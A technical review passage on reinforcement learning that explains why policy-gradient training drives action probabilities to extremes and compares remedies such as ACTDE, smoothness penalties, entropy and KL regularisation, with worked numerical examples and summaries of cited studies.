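Even without sampling, the plain gradient can favour one correct answer over another that earns the same reward. Suppose a model gives 40% to correct answer A, 30% to correct answer B and 30% to a wrong answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.3. Each logit changes by the step size times the answer's probability times its advantage, so a step size of 1 raises A's logit by 0.12 and B's by 0.09. A's lead over B grows at every step as long as the wrong answer has any probability. An exact natural-gradient update would raise both logits equally and preserve the ratio of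 A's probability to B's.

Sampling breaks ties under either update. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-sharpening for training that reduces the probability of any correct answer. The paper starts from an objective that combines the advantage with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so none of them loses probability. In practice, training uses only a handful of sampled answers per question. An answer that isn't in the batch gets no direct increase, and it loses probability if the batch raises the total weight of the answers before rescaling.

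Suppose the model above samples four answers and gets A three times and the wrong answer once. With normalised advantages and a penalty coefficient of 1, their formula for the best policy given this batch multiplies A's weight by 1.54 and the wrong answer's by 0.65, and leaves B's unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 55.5% for A, 27.0% for B and 17.5% for the wrong answer. B loses three percentage points even though it is correct. This makes B less likely to appear in the next batch, so the loss can compound. A single gradient step moves the policy only part of the way towards this result.

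Fan and colleagues tested this with a small classifier with four labels (Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese). They showed it only Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". In every setting they tried, the classifier eventually put nearly all its probability on one of the two, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger batches only delayed the collapse. Normalising the advantages slowed it, while optimisers that build up momentum from past gradients generally made it faster.

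A second test with the same classifier, meant to show that collapse on one kind of input spreads to similar ones, is less convincing. Accuracy on Siamese cats fell while the classifier trained on Persians, but the label "Siamese" was never rewarded during that training, so the classifier may just have learned to avoid it.

Fan and colleagues' evidence for full-sized language models is indirect. They gave extra weight to correct answers on questions the model usually failed, so that training on easy questions would push less probability onto familiar answers. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 76.4% with GRPO to 78.8%, averaged over six maths tests. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.2%. Both comparisons use each method's best checkpoint. The gains fit the explanation, but giving more weight to hard questions could help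 for other reasons.

### Would a different update equation prevent collapse?

In the LessWrong post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute part of the problem to how algorithms such as PPO calculate the advantage. They imagine a model completing "We had a", with a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". The advantage is the reward minus the model's estimate of the state's value. In their example, this estimate starts at zero and then equals the last reward received.

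The model first tries "wedding", which has an advantage of 1, so the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 73%. When the model next tries "party", the advantage is the reward of 0.5 minus the value estimate of 1, or −0.5, so the probability of "wedding" rises again, to 82%. The value estimate then drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again. This cycle can repeat forever, and the model keeps learning from a reward it has already received many times.

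Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts an estimate of the chosen action's value, Q(s, a), instead of the state's value. After one try of each word, both estimates are correct, so the advantages are zero and the updates stop, leaving the probability of "wedding" at 62%.

Several readers replied that the learning rate caused the value estimate to fluctuate, or that the real problem was too little exploration. The two-reward example partly supports them, because the policy there goes to an extreme even though its value estimate is always exact. Fluctuating estimates can speed up the collapse, but the linear objective is enough to cause it. ACTDE avoids the collapse because it no longer maximises expected reward. With a 62% probability on the better action, the model earns an average reward of 0.81 when it could earn 1.

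The 62% also depends on Q's learning rate, α, which has nothing to do with the quality of the words. Each update moves Q by α times the error but moves the word's logit by the whole error, so the total change in a logit is the total change in Q divided by α. The example uses α = 1. With α = 0.1, the log-odds settle at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and "wedding" ends at 99.3%. With α = 0.01, the log-odds reach 50, which is practically certainty. ACTDE limits how far the logits move, but the limit can be very high, and the resulting probabilities are no better calibrated than before.

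Leaving some probability on every action can also be harmful. One reader gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for an action that may injure a co-worker. If the two actions start out equally likely and α = 1, ACTDE would leave the dangerous action with a probability of about 1 in 24,000, which is too high for a robot that makes thousands of choices a day.

Einhorn tried PPO and ACTDE on a small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and PPO learned it immediately. ACTDE also alternated at first, but over 10,000 epochs its policy drifted towards randomness. The authors thought it might be heading for equal probabilities whatever the rewards, which would be a failure to learn. Results varied between runs and with details of the implementation. PPO's near-certainty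 was correct in this game, so the experiment shows that ACTDE can prevent collapse but not that preventing it helped.

### Continuous actions go to their limits

A robot controller often chooses a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint. Maximising reward can then drive the size of the action to an extreme, as well as its probability. Engineers call a controller "bang-bang" if it only uses full force in one direction or the other.

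Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace this to the same linearity. They consider a system whose rate of change depends linearly on the action a, which must lie between −1 and 1. The reward is a function of the state, minus any penalty c(a) for acting. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, implies that the best action at each moment maximises k · a − c(a), where k is the value of pushing the system slightly further in the positive direction at that moment.

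| Cost of acting | Quantity to maximise | Best action if k = 0.6 | Best action if k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k · a | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to force | k · a − \|a\| | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to force squared | k · a − a² | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Without a cost, full force is optimal whenever k is positive, however small, and the principle doesn't determine the action when k is zero. A cost proportional to force can also make zero force optimal, but only the squared cost makes moderate force optimal.

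Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms, including PPO, and replaced the usual Gaussian policy with a Bernoulli policy, which can choose only the minimum or maximum value in each dimension of the action. They trained both kinds of policy on simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, and the Bernoulli policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones.

The Gaussian policies could have chosen moderate actions, but they too mostly used extreme ones, particularly in tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot finger. In a task that involves swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, the Gaussian policy used full force for the swing and almost none for balancing. That task penalises acting, and the Bernoulli policy scored lower because it could not push gently.

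Bernoulli policies might do well only because extreme actions help the agent explore. An experiment tested this by training new policies to copy an already trained Gaussian policy, which removed the need to explore. The Bernoulli copies performed about as well as the Gaussian copies on every task except humanoid walking, another task that penalises acting.

In these simulations, extreme actions were often a correct response to a reward that ignored energy use and wear. On a real robot, the remedy would be to penalise both in the reward. But Seyde and colleagues found that penalising large actions can make Gaussian policies explore less, so the agent may never find good behaviour.

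### Q-learning keeps the gap finite

Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of each action, and the agent chooses by comparing the predictions. Each update moves the prediction for the chosen action towards the observed result, and the prediction stops changing when the two agree. If two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, their predicted values settle at 1.0 and 0.9 however long training lasts, whereas the logits of a policy-gradient agent keep moving apart.

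*Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) compared a policy-gradient agent with a Q-learning agent on images of handwritten digits. Each agent guessed the digit and earned 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. The policy-gradient agent learned only from correct guesses, each of which raised the logit of the chosen digit and lowered the other nine. Because the agent used a single layer of weights and pixel values are never negative, these updates shifted the logits for other images in the same direction. Digits that the agent guessed correctly early on therefore became more likely guesses across all images, and for most of its training the agent never guessed 2, 7 or 8. The Q-learning agent changed only the output for the digit it had guessed, and it did not neglect digits in this way, although both agents solved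 the task in a similar time.

The paper's conclusion that Q-learning maintains higher policy entropy is based on batch-entropy, which doesn't measure how certain an agent is about any one image. Batch-entropy is the entropy of the action probabilities averaged over all the images. If the ten digits are equally common, an agent that identifies every image with complete certainty and an agent that guesses at random both have a batch-entropy of 2.30, the maximum. The Q-learning agent in this test always took the action with the highest predicted value, so its entropy on each image was zero throughout.

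Q-learning agents can be just as extreme as policy-gradient agents, but their extreme choices come from the rule that turns estimated values into actions, which a developer can change after training. If two actions have estimated values of 1.0 and 0.9, always taking the higher-valued action gives it a probability of 100%, while a softmax at temperature 1 gives it 52%. The estimated gap of 0.1 is still available under either rule.

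## How extreme confidence relates to overfitting and to noise

Maximising reward can push action probabilities to extremes even in a perfect training run, so certainty alone is not evidence of a fault. People often associate it with overfitting and sensitivity to noise. A policy overfits if it does much better in the situations it trained on than in new ones of the same kind. A policy is sensitive to noise if a small error in what it observes changes what it does.

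Both faults can occur without certainty. Keshari's policy for the game heist, for example, had nearly maximum entropy but did not clearly beat random play on new levels. A policy that is certain of the right action everywhere has neither fault.

### Memorising the training levels

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents on a limited number of random seeds and tested them on 100 new ones. In one task, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The seed fixes where the box is, so an agent that trains on one seed can simply learn one throw.

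Returns in Thrower are negative, so values closer to zero are better. On new seeds, the average return was about −99 after training on one seed, −74 after two, −52 after five and −50 after 100. Training on five box positions therefore worked nearly as well as training on 100. But in a harder version, with five boxes and a number specifying which one the arm should hit, agents still overfitted when trained on 100 seeds. When they trained on only one seed, their return on new seeds rose at first and then fell as training continued.

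A second test checked whether agents could memorise random rewards. The researchers divided the states into three ranges and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number that was fixed for each seed but differed between seeds. An agent trained on one seed learned the random rewards. An agent trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, until the researchers randomised all three ranges.

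### Learning from irrelevant features

An agent may also rely on things it sees that don't affect how the environment works. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting. They trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving to the right. Heat maps of what influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and background objects such as clouds. These all change as the character advances, so they show how far it has got in a familiar level.

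An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Since the researchers changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the scoreboard caused some of the failures on new levels, though the gain was only about 10%.

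Song and colleagues then built tasks in which the levels differed only in what the agent saw. One part of each observation shows the state in the same way on every level, and the other part shows it in a way specific to the level. In the simplest version, the right action is a linear function of the state, and an agent can calculate it from either part. A policy can therefore take a share α of its action from the common part and 1 − α from the level-specific part. On a single training level, every α gives the same actions and reward, but only α = 1 works on all levels. For a one-step version of the task, they prove that gradient descent from a random start leaves some weight on the level-specific part.

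Networks with more parameters didn't always memorise more. When agents saw only the level-specific part, a network with about 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels of one task, while another with 823,000 parameters and more layers couldn't memorise two. The larger network also did better on new levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. Networks with the same training score can also perform differently on new levels. Of the networks trained on 100 CoinRun levels, 13 reached the maximum score of 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5.

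### How certainty carries over to new levels

The weights that produce large logits on training levels also compute the policy's logits on new levels.

Suppose a game character should jump if there is a gap ahead and run otherwise. One input feature is +1 at a gap and −1 elsewhere. In the training levels, a background pattern happens to give a second feature that is +2 at every gap and −2 elsewhere. The logit margin (the logit for jumping minus the logit for running) is w₁ times the gap feature plus w₂ times the background feature. If both weights start at zero, each policy-gradient update changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, because each weight's change is proportional to its feature.

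| Stage of training | w₁ and w₂ | Probability of jumping at a training gap | Probability of jumping at a new gap with the background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 and 0.8 | 88% | 23% |
| Late | 1.6 and 3.2 | 99.97% | 0.8% |

The early policy already tends to run into the new gap. Further training makes it more reliable on the training levels but almost certain of the wrong action on the new one. A policy with weights of 8 and 0 would also have a 99.97% chance of jumping at a training gap, but it would be just as confident at the new gap and would be right. We therefore can't tell from a policy's confidence on the training levels which feature it has learned to use.

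The softmax does not penalise large logits. In Song and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, the networks' weights generally kept growing even as training performance began to level off, and their size predicted performance on new levels poorly. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can be overconfident about some actions and still do well in testing. An agent may survive a confident mistake that does little harm, or never reach the state where it would make one. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence of failed and successful episodes, so their experiments show that overfitting occurs but not that it causes confident errors.

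### Whether policies become less sure on unfamiliar inputs

If training reduces entropy only in familiar situations, high entropy could indicate that the agent is in a new one. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on CoinRun in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They trained 40 agents with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. They then used entropy to distinguish states on the training levels from states on new ones.

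The fully trained policies had a median AUROC of only 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76), where guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used only the images had medians of 0.65 to 0.69. The best score, 0.74, came from the entropy of the same networks after the first of 150 updates. The abstract's description of the method as reliable applies at best to this early snapshot. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network responds to general features of the images, and that later training replaces these with features that matter for play. If so, the early entropy is weak evidence of whether the agent knows what to do.

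A new level also isn't necessarily a hard one. A policy that has learned to jump over gaps should be confident at a gap it has never seen, but a perfect novelty detector would raise a false alarm there. For deciding when to call a human, whether the agent is about to fail matters more than whether the situation is new.

Neural networks often become less certain when an input is very different from their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers and other supervised networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach a constant, usually close to the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which usually leaves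 every label's probability well below 1.

The proposed explanation is that trained weights respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input. Measurements inside several networks were consistent with this explanation.

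But the pattern has exceptions. Inputs designed to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal inputs and moved the output further from the constant. The output of a network that estimated age from photographs also moved away from the constant when researchers added speckled noise, possibly because the network processed the rough texture as wrinkles. The reversed background in the jumping example is a similar case. Both features have their usual size, so the signal doesn't shrink and the policy is confidently wrong.

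Kang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and there is reason to expect a different result there. Suppose going right earns a reward of 1 in 60% of training situations and going left earns 1 in the other 40%. If neither can see its input, a network that imitates the correct choices does best by giving right a probability of 60% and left 40%, while a policy that maximises expected reward does best by always going right. If such a policy also fell back on its best constant answer far from its training data, it would become more certain there.

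The choice of prediction target can make a network's fallback safer. In another experiment, an agent earned 1 for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake, and received 0 if it abstained. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. Networks that predicted the reward of each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers, for which abstaining was never a correct answer in training, almost never abstained.

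Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, later found a further weakness in detectors that examine one step at a time. They studied errors that persist, such as those from a smudge on a camera lens. They trained agents with random noise that was independent at each step, then tested them with noise that was correlated over time but no stronger. A leading detector, which predicts the next state and flags large prediction errors, had an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations. Their own detector, which looks for patterns over the last ten steps, scored higher in 17 of 18 such tests.

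The older detector was better at catching many severe, sudden changes, so neither detector is enough alone. Nasvytis and colleagues didn't test policy entropy, but a single entropy reading also measures only one step and could easily miss a slow drift. Disagreement between separately trained policies may be more promising, as the 2026 study of robot policies suggested.

### How steep a policy is

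Reducing overfitting doesn't necessarily make an agent tolerant of noise. Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the observations of their Thrower agents and measured the returns on new seeds.

| Training seeds | No noise | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −106.0 | −114.8 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −69.0 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −64.2 | −93.7 |

The agent trained on 100 seeds was best at every noise level, but it lost 44 points under the stronger noise. The agent trained on one seed lost only 16, partly because it started lower. Agents trained on five seeds did almost as well on new box positions as those trained on 100, but under the stronger noise they lost nearly all the benefit of the extra seeds.

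A policy with two actions shows how noise sensitivity relates to confidence. Let m(x) be the logit margin for observation x. The probability of the first action is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(x)))

Differentiating this gives

dp/dx = p(1 − p) · m′(x)

where m′(x) is the slope of the margin. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes certain. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the slope and how close the policy is to switching between actions.

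Suppose the margin is 2x for one policy and 50x for another. Both prefer the first action when x is positive and the second when it is negative, so their greedy actions always match. The table gives the probability of the first action at four observations.

| Observation x | Slope 2 | Slope 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.35 | 0.668 | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.993 |
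| −0.05 | 0.475 | 0.076 |

If an error of 0.15 moves the observation from 0.10 to −0.05, the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.475 under the shallow policy and from 0.993 to 0.076 under the steep one. If the same error moves the observation from 0.50 to 0.35, the probability falls by six percentage points under the shallow policy and hardly changes under the steep one. The steep policy is more stable far from the boundary at zero.

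The derivative is reliable only for very small errors. At x = 0.10 it is 0.33 for the steep policy and 0.50 for the shallow one, which makes the steep policy look safer. But for the steep policy, the derivative predicts a fall of only 5 percentage points, while the actual fall is 92 points. Auditors testing a policy's sensitivity should therefore use errors as large as those the real sensors make.

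A probability of 0.993 doesn't determine the slope either. The steep policy reaches it at x = 0.10 and the shallow one at x = 2.5, which is 25 times farther from the boundary. Noise is therefore much less likely to change the shallow policy's action, even though both policies are equally confident.

A steep policy also does not always do worse than a shallow one when observations are noisy. Suppose the true value is 0.10, the first action is correct, and the sensor adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each policy samples its action, the steep one is right about 83% of the time and the shallow one about 55%. Steepness does more harm if the policy has learned the boundary in the wrong place, if switching back and forth itself lowers performance, or if someone chooses the errors deliberately.

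For a Gaussian policy, confidence and sensitivity are even easier to separate. The policy's entropy depends only on the standard deviation, while an error in the observation also moves the mean. A robot controller can have a tiny standard deviation and look extremely certain whether its mean action changes slowly or abruptly with the input.

### Small errors that grow over time

An error at one step changes the action, which changes the next state and therefore the next action. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast such errors grow in seven simulated control tasks. They trained policies with the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, then compared episodes that began in almost the same state, with all other randomness removed from the simulations.

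The paper's measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two episodes start a tiny distance d apart, the distance after t steps is roughly d · exp(λt). The episodes converge if λ is negative. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until they reach the limits of the available movements. The paper calls a system chaotic if it has a positive λ but stays within such limits.

All three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour in the four harder tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running robot. In the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 were stable, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. Dreamer V3 had a λ of 0.169 per step in the task where the walker must stand. At that rate, an error doubles every four steps, and an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps.

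Chaotic movement can still earn a high reward, because a robot may walk well in many slightly different ways. But it can also lower the reward. With one SAC walking policy, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to large differences in total reward. A policy with a good average return can therefore still do badly from some starting positions.

λ was zero in every task with a controller that did nothing, so the trained policies contributed to the chaos. This comparison doesn't show how much of the chaos was unavoidable, since the passive controller doesn't walk or run. It also doesn't show whether chaos is related to confidence, because Young and Pugeault tested deterministic policies and didn't measure action probabilities.

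A small change in a policy's weights can have a similar effect. Block, Foster and colleagues (*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, 2023) trained networks to copy an expert that controlled simulated walking robots. The average error in predicting the expert's next action fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000-step episodes swung sharply, sometimes from one gradient update to the next. As a result, policies saved only a few updates apart could differ greatly in how well they walked.

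The swings continued even when the network received fresh demonstrations at every training step, so overfitting was not the cause. Block and colleagues tried 278 variations. Changing the network's architecture or adding standard regularisation didn't remove the swings. Larger batches, a rapidly falling learning rate, and a moving average of the weights from recent updates each reduced them. These three changes all reduce the effect of random variation in the gradients, which is strong evidence that this variation caused the swings.

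These policies were also deterministic, so the result isn't evidence that confidence causes instability. It does matter for measuring calibration, because a success rate measured at one checkpoint may not hold at the next, even if the two policies choose nearly identical actions in any given state.

### Training a policy to be less sensitive

In the worst case for a policy, an adversary chooses each error to do the most damage. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary may replace the agent's observation with another from a permitted set, such as all values within 0.15 of the true one. The agent acts on the false observation, but the environment responds according to the true state.

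If the true value is 0.10, an adversary with this budget can make the steep policy take the wrong action 92% of the time and the shallow policy 52.5% of the time. The total variation distance between the action probabilities for the true and false observations measures the adversary's effect on each policy. With two actions, this distance is the change in p, which is 0.917 for the steep policy and 0.075 for the shallow one. If the actions' rewards differ by at most D, the false observation reduces the expected reward of a single decision by at most D times this distance. Huan Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for whole episodes, based on the largest distance in any state.

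Their smoothness penalty follows from the bound. For each training state, the algorithm searches for the permitted observation that changes the action probabilities most, and it adds a measure of that change to the training loss. In their tests, agents trained with the penalty generally withstood attacks on their observations better than agents trained without it. This comparison is causal evidence that the penalty helps, at least against the kinds of attack they tested.

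A policy can be confident and still have a small penalty. The steep policy's penalty would be almost zero at x = 0.50, because no permitted error brings x near the boundary. At x = 0.10, training could reduce the penalty by making the policy less steep, or by moving the boundary further away if the reward allows it.

Against an adversary, though, an uncertain policy can be the best one available. Suppose only going left earns a reward in one state, and only going right does in another. If the adversary can make either state look like the other, every deterministic policy fails completely in at least one of them. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability succeeds half the time in both. The theorem that a deterministic policy can be optimal doesn't apply here, because it assumes the agent observes the true state.

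Young and Pugeault penalised the growth of errors over time instead. Dreamer V3 learns a model that predicts future states, and they used it to generate three possible futures from the same starting point, then penalised the policy for differences between them. The exponent λ fell in six of seven tasks. For the standing walker, it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the average reward fell only from 973 to 962. Much of the original instability was therefore unnecessary for the task.

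The penalty also improved rewards under noisy observations in four of the six tasks, but the reduction in λ doesn't explain this pattern well. The standing walker had the largest reduction, yet it performed about as well under noise as it did without the penalty. In one of the four tasks that improved, swinging up a pole on a cart, λ rose slightly. With only three training runs per task, some of these differences may be chance. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the penalty helps under noise than it does for any particular explanation of why.

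Too much smoothing can be dangerous, because a controller has to respond to what it observes. Suppose a robot's tilt grows by 20% per step if nothing corrects it, and the policy subtracts k times the tilt it observes. The next tilt is then (1.2 − k) times the current one. At k = 2.5 the factor is −1.3, so the robot overshoots by more each time. Reducing k to 1 makes the factor 0.2, and the robot quickly steadies itself. But if a smoothness penalty pushes k down to 0.1, the factor is 1.1 and the robot slowly falls over. Developers therefore need to tune the penalty's strength on the task itself, using sensor errors of a realistic size.

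## Entropy regularisation: what it fixes and what it costs

Smoothness penalties limit how sharply a policy responds to its observations. Entropy regularisation instead changes the objective that drives probabilities to extremes, by adding a policy entropy term that shrinks as the policy becomes more certain.

### The objective and its solution

Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the regularised objective as the expected sum, over all steps t, of

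γ^t · [r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t))]

The positive coefficient α sets how much reward the agent should give up to gain one nat of entropy. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes ordinary expected return.

For a single decision, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Moving a little probability from action b to action a changes this quantity at a rate of [Q(a) − α ln π(a)] − [Q(b) − α ln π(b)]. At the maximum no such move can help, so Q(a) − α ln π(a) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

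π(a) = exp(Q(a) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b) / α)

This is a softmax with action values as the logits and α as the temperature. With two actions, the log-odds equal the difference in their values divided by α. The table applies this to actions worth 1.0 and 0.9.

| Coefficient | Log-odds | Probability of the better action | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73% | 0.973 |
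| 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% | 1.000 |

Ordinary training pushes the two logits apart without limit. The regularised objective prevents this because it adds a term, −α ln π(a), that grows as an action becomes less likely. The term is 0.7α for an action with a probability of 50% and 9.2α for one with a probability of 0.01%. With α = 0.1, the agent still takes the apparently worse action in 27% of decisions, so it can find out whether its estimates are wrong. This reduces the risk of committing to a bad action early in training.

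With n actions and a regularisation coefficient of α, the best regularised policy gives up some reward, but at most α ln n per decision. For two actions and a coefficient of 0.1, the limit is 0.069 and the actual loss is 0.027. Over a long episode with a discount factor of 0.99, these losses could add up to as much as 6.9 points.

### Why softer probabilities are not calibrated

The solution depends only on the estimated values and the coefficient, so it ignores how much data supports the estimates. In the cup example, the grips had estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99, and given the data, the handle was 55% likely to be better. A coefficient of 0.05 happens to give the handle a probability of 55% as well. Suppose the robot then collects 250 times as much data and the estimates stay the same. The chance that the handle is better rises to about 98%, but the regularised policy still chooses it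 55% of the time.

The scale of the rewards also affects the probabilities. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the coefficient at 0.1, the probability of the better action in the table rises from 73% to 99.995%, although the task is the same.

Duplicate actions also distort the probabilities. Suppose one button moves a character right, which is worth 1.0, and three buttons move it left, which is worth 0.9. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the right button gets 48% of the probability and the left buttons get 17.5% each. The character therefore moves left 52% of the time, even though left is worse. Many of the ProcGen games that Keshari studied have such duplicates.

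An entropy bonus therefore makes a policy less extreme without making its probabilities match any particular event.

### Fixed and learned coefficients

The simplest method is to fix the coefficient in advance. The formula gives a starting point if the developer knows which differences in value matter. For example, to make the policy 95% likely to choose an action that is better by 0.1, α should be 0.1 / ln 19, or 0.034. These differences are rarely known before training. *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best coefficient depends on the size of the rewards, the number of action dimensions and the task's local optima. If the task needs precise actions, the developer may also have to lower the coefficient to zero by the end of training.

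Algorithms also differ in which entropy they count. PPO's usual bonus rewards entropy in the states the agent visits but leaves the estimated advantages unchanged. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds the entropy of later steps to the action values, so an action can get a high value because it leads to states where the agent can behave randomly. For a state with two actions valued at 1.0 and 0.9 and an entropy coefficient of 0.1, SAC would value the state at 1.03, more than the value of either action.

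A later version of SAC learns the coefficient α. The developer sets a target for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. This removes the dependence on reward units. To hold the two-action policy at 90% and 10%, an entropy of 0.33 nats, the algorithm would learn an α of 0.046. If every reward were ten times as large, it would learn 0.46 and the policy would stay the same.

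But the developer must now choose the target, and a bad target can hurt performance. If the gap between the two actions grew from 0.1 to 0.5, the algorithm would raise the coefficient until the policy was back at 90% and 10%. The agent would then lose an average of 0.05 per decision by sometimes taking the worse action, instead of 0.01. With many states, the policy can be precise in some and random in others, because the target applies to the average entropy across states. Yan and colleagues object that a fixed target may still be too low for exploration early in training and too high for fine control later.

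### Staying close to a reference policy

Another option is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually by a coefficient τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The best policy for one decision is then proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a) / τ). If the reference policy gives the better of the two actions a probability of 20%, a coefficient of 0.1 raises it to 40%, compared with 73% under an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the two methods have the same solution.

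This method is useful when the reference contains knowledge worth keeping. For example, an agent that learns only from recorded data may have poor value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Taricco warns that an entropy bonus can push the agent towards those actions, while a penalty for leaving the policy that produced the data discourages this. But the penalty also preserves the reference's mistakes, and any action the reference gives zero probability keeps zero probability.

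The penalty can prevent collapse only if the reference policy stays fixed. Some algorithms use the policy from the previous update as the reference, which limits the size of each step but not the total change. For a single decision, this gives the natural-gradient update, which still drives probabilities towards 0 or 1.

### Hard floors on randomness

A bonus influences the action probabilities only indirectly, so Yan and colleagues set limits on them instead. For continuous actions, their method keeps the standard deviation of the Gaussian above a floor. For a choice among K actions, it limits the difference between the largest and smallest logits to a range d, by raising the temperature whenever the range would be wider. Every action then has a probability of at least

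exp(−d) / (exp(−d) + K − 1)

The limits relax as the agent earns a larger fraction of the maximum possible reward for the task. If d starts at 2 and ends at 15, an agent with two actions must give each a probability of at least 12% at the start, 0.02% when it earns half the maximum, and 0.00003% at the end. Yan and colleagues report faster and more stable learning on a range of simulated robot tasks, with final performance that matched or beat strong baselines.

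The floor on action probabilities makes it easy to see how much randomness remains, but it is the same in every state. A robot that must take every action at least 12% of the time will also take dangerous ones. The floor falls as average progress rises, so it can drop almost to zero while the agent still fails in rare situations. If the developer doesn't know the maximum reward, they have to estimate it from past episodes to measure progress.

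### Selective methods for language models

A uniform entropy bonus is particularly hard to set for a language model, because the model chooses among so many tokens. Suppose one token is worth 1 and 99,999 others are worth 0. With a coefficient of 0.1, the good token has a probability of only 18%, because the others' small probabilities add up. With a coefficient of 0.05, it has a probability of 99.98%, but an answer of 1,000 such tokens still has a 19% chance of containing at least one bad token.

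Researchers have therefore tried to preserve entropy in RLVR only where it seems useful. Cui and colleagues, for example, place limits on a few high-covariance tokens. Taricco lists two other approaches. Entropy-based advantage shaping adjusts each token's advantage according to how uncertain the model was when choosing it, which can give more credit to decisions between different lines of reasoning. Positive-advantage reweighting changes how strongly training responds to better-than-average answers relative to worse-than-average ones.

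RLVR can also penalise a model for diverging from the original model it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty protects the model's general abilities, but it can limit useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from recent preprints, and Taricco treats it as preliminary. Entropy predicted accuracy poorly in Yu and colleagues' comparison, so developers should judge a method by its accuracy on one attempt and on many, and use entropy mainly to diagnose problems.

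### Robustness to a changed reward

A policy that spreads its choices can be harder to defeat. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove that the regularised objective with α = 1 equals the agent's worst-case reward in a game where the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then changes the rewards. The adversary chooses any probability distribution q over the actions in each state, which changes the reward for each action from r(a) to r(a) − ln q(a). The agent's expected reward is lowest when q equals the policy π. The average of −ln π(a) is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case reward is the policy's original expected reward plus its entropy.

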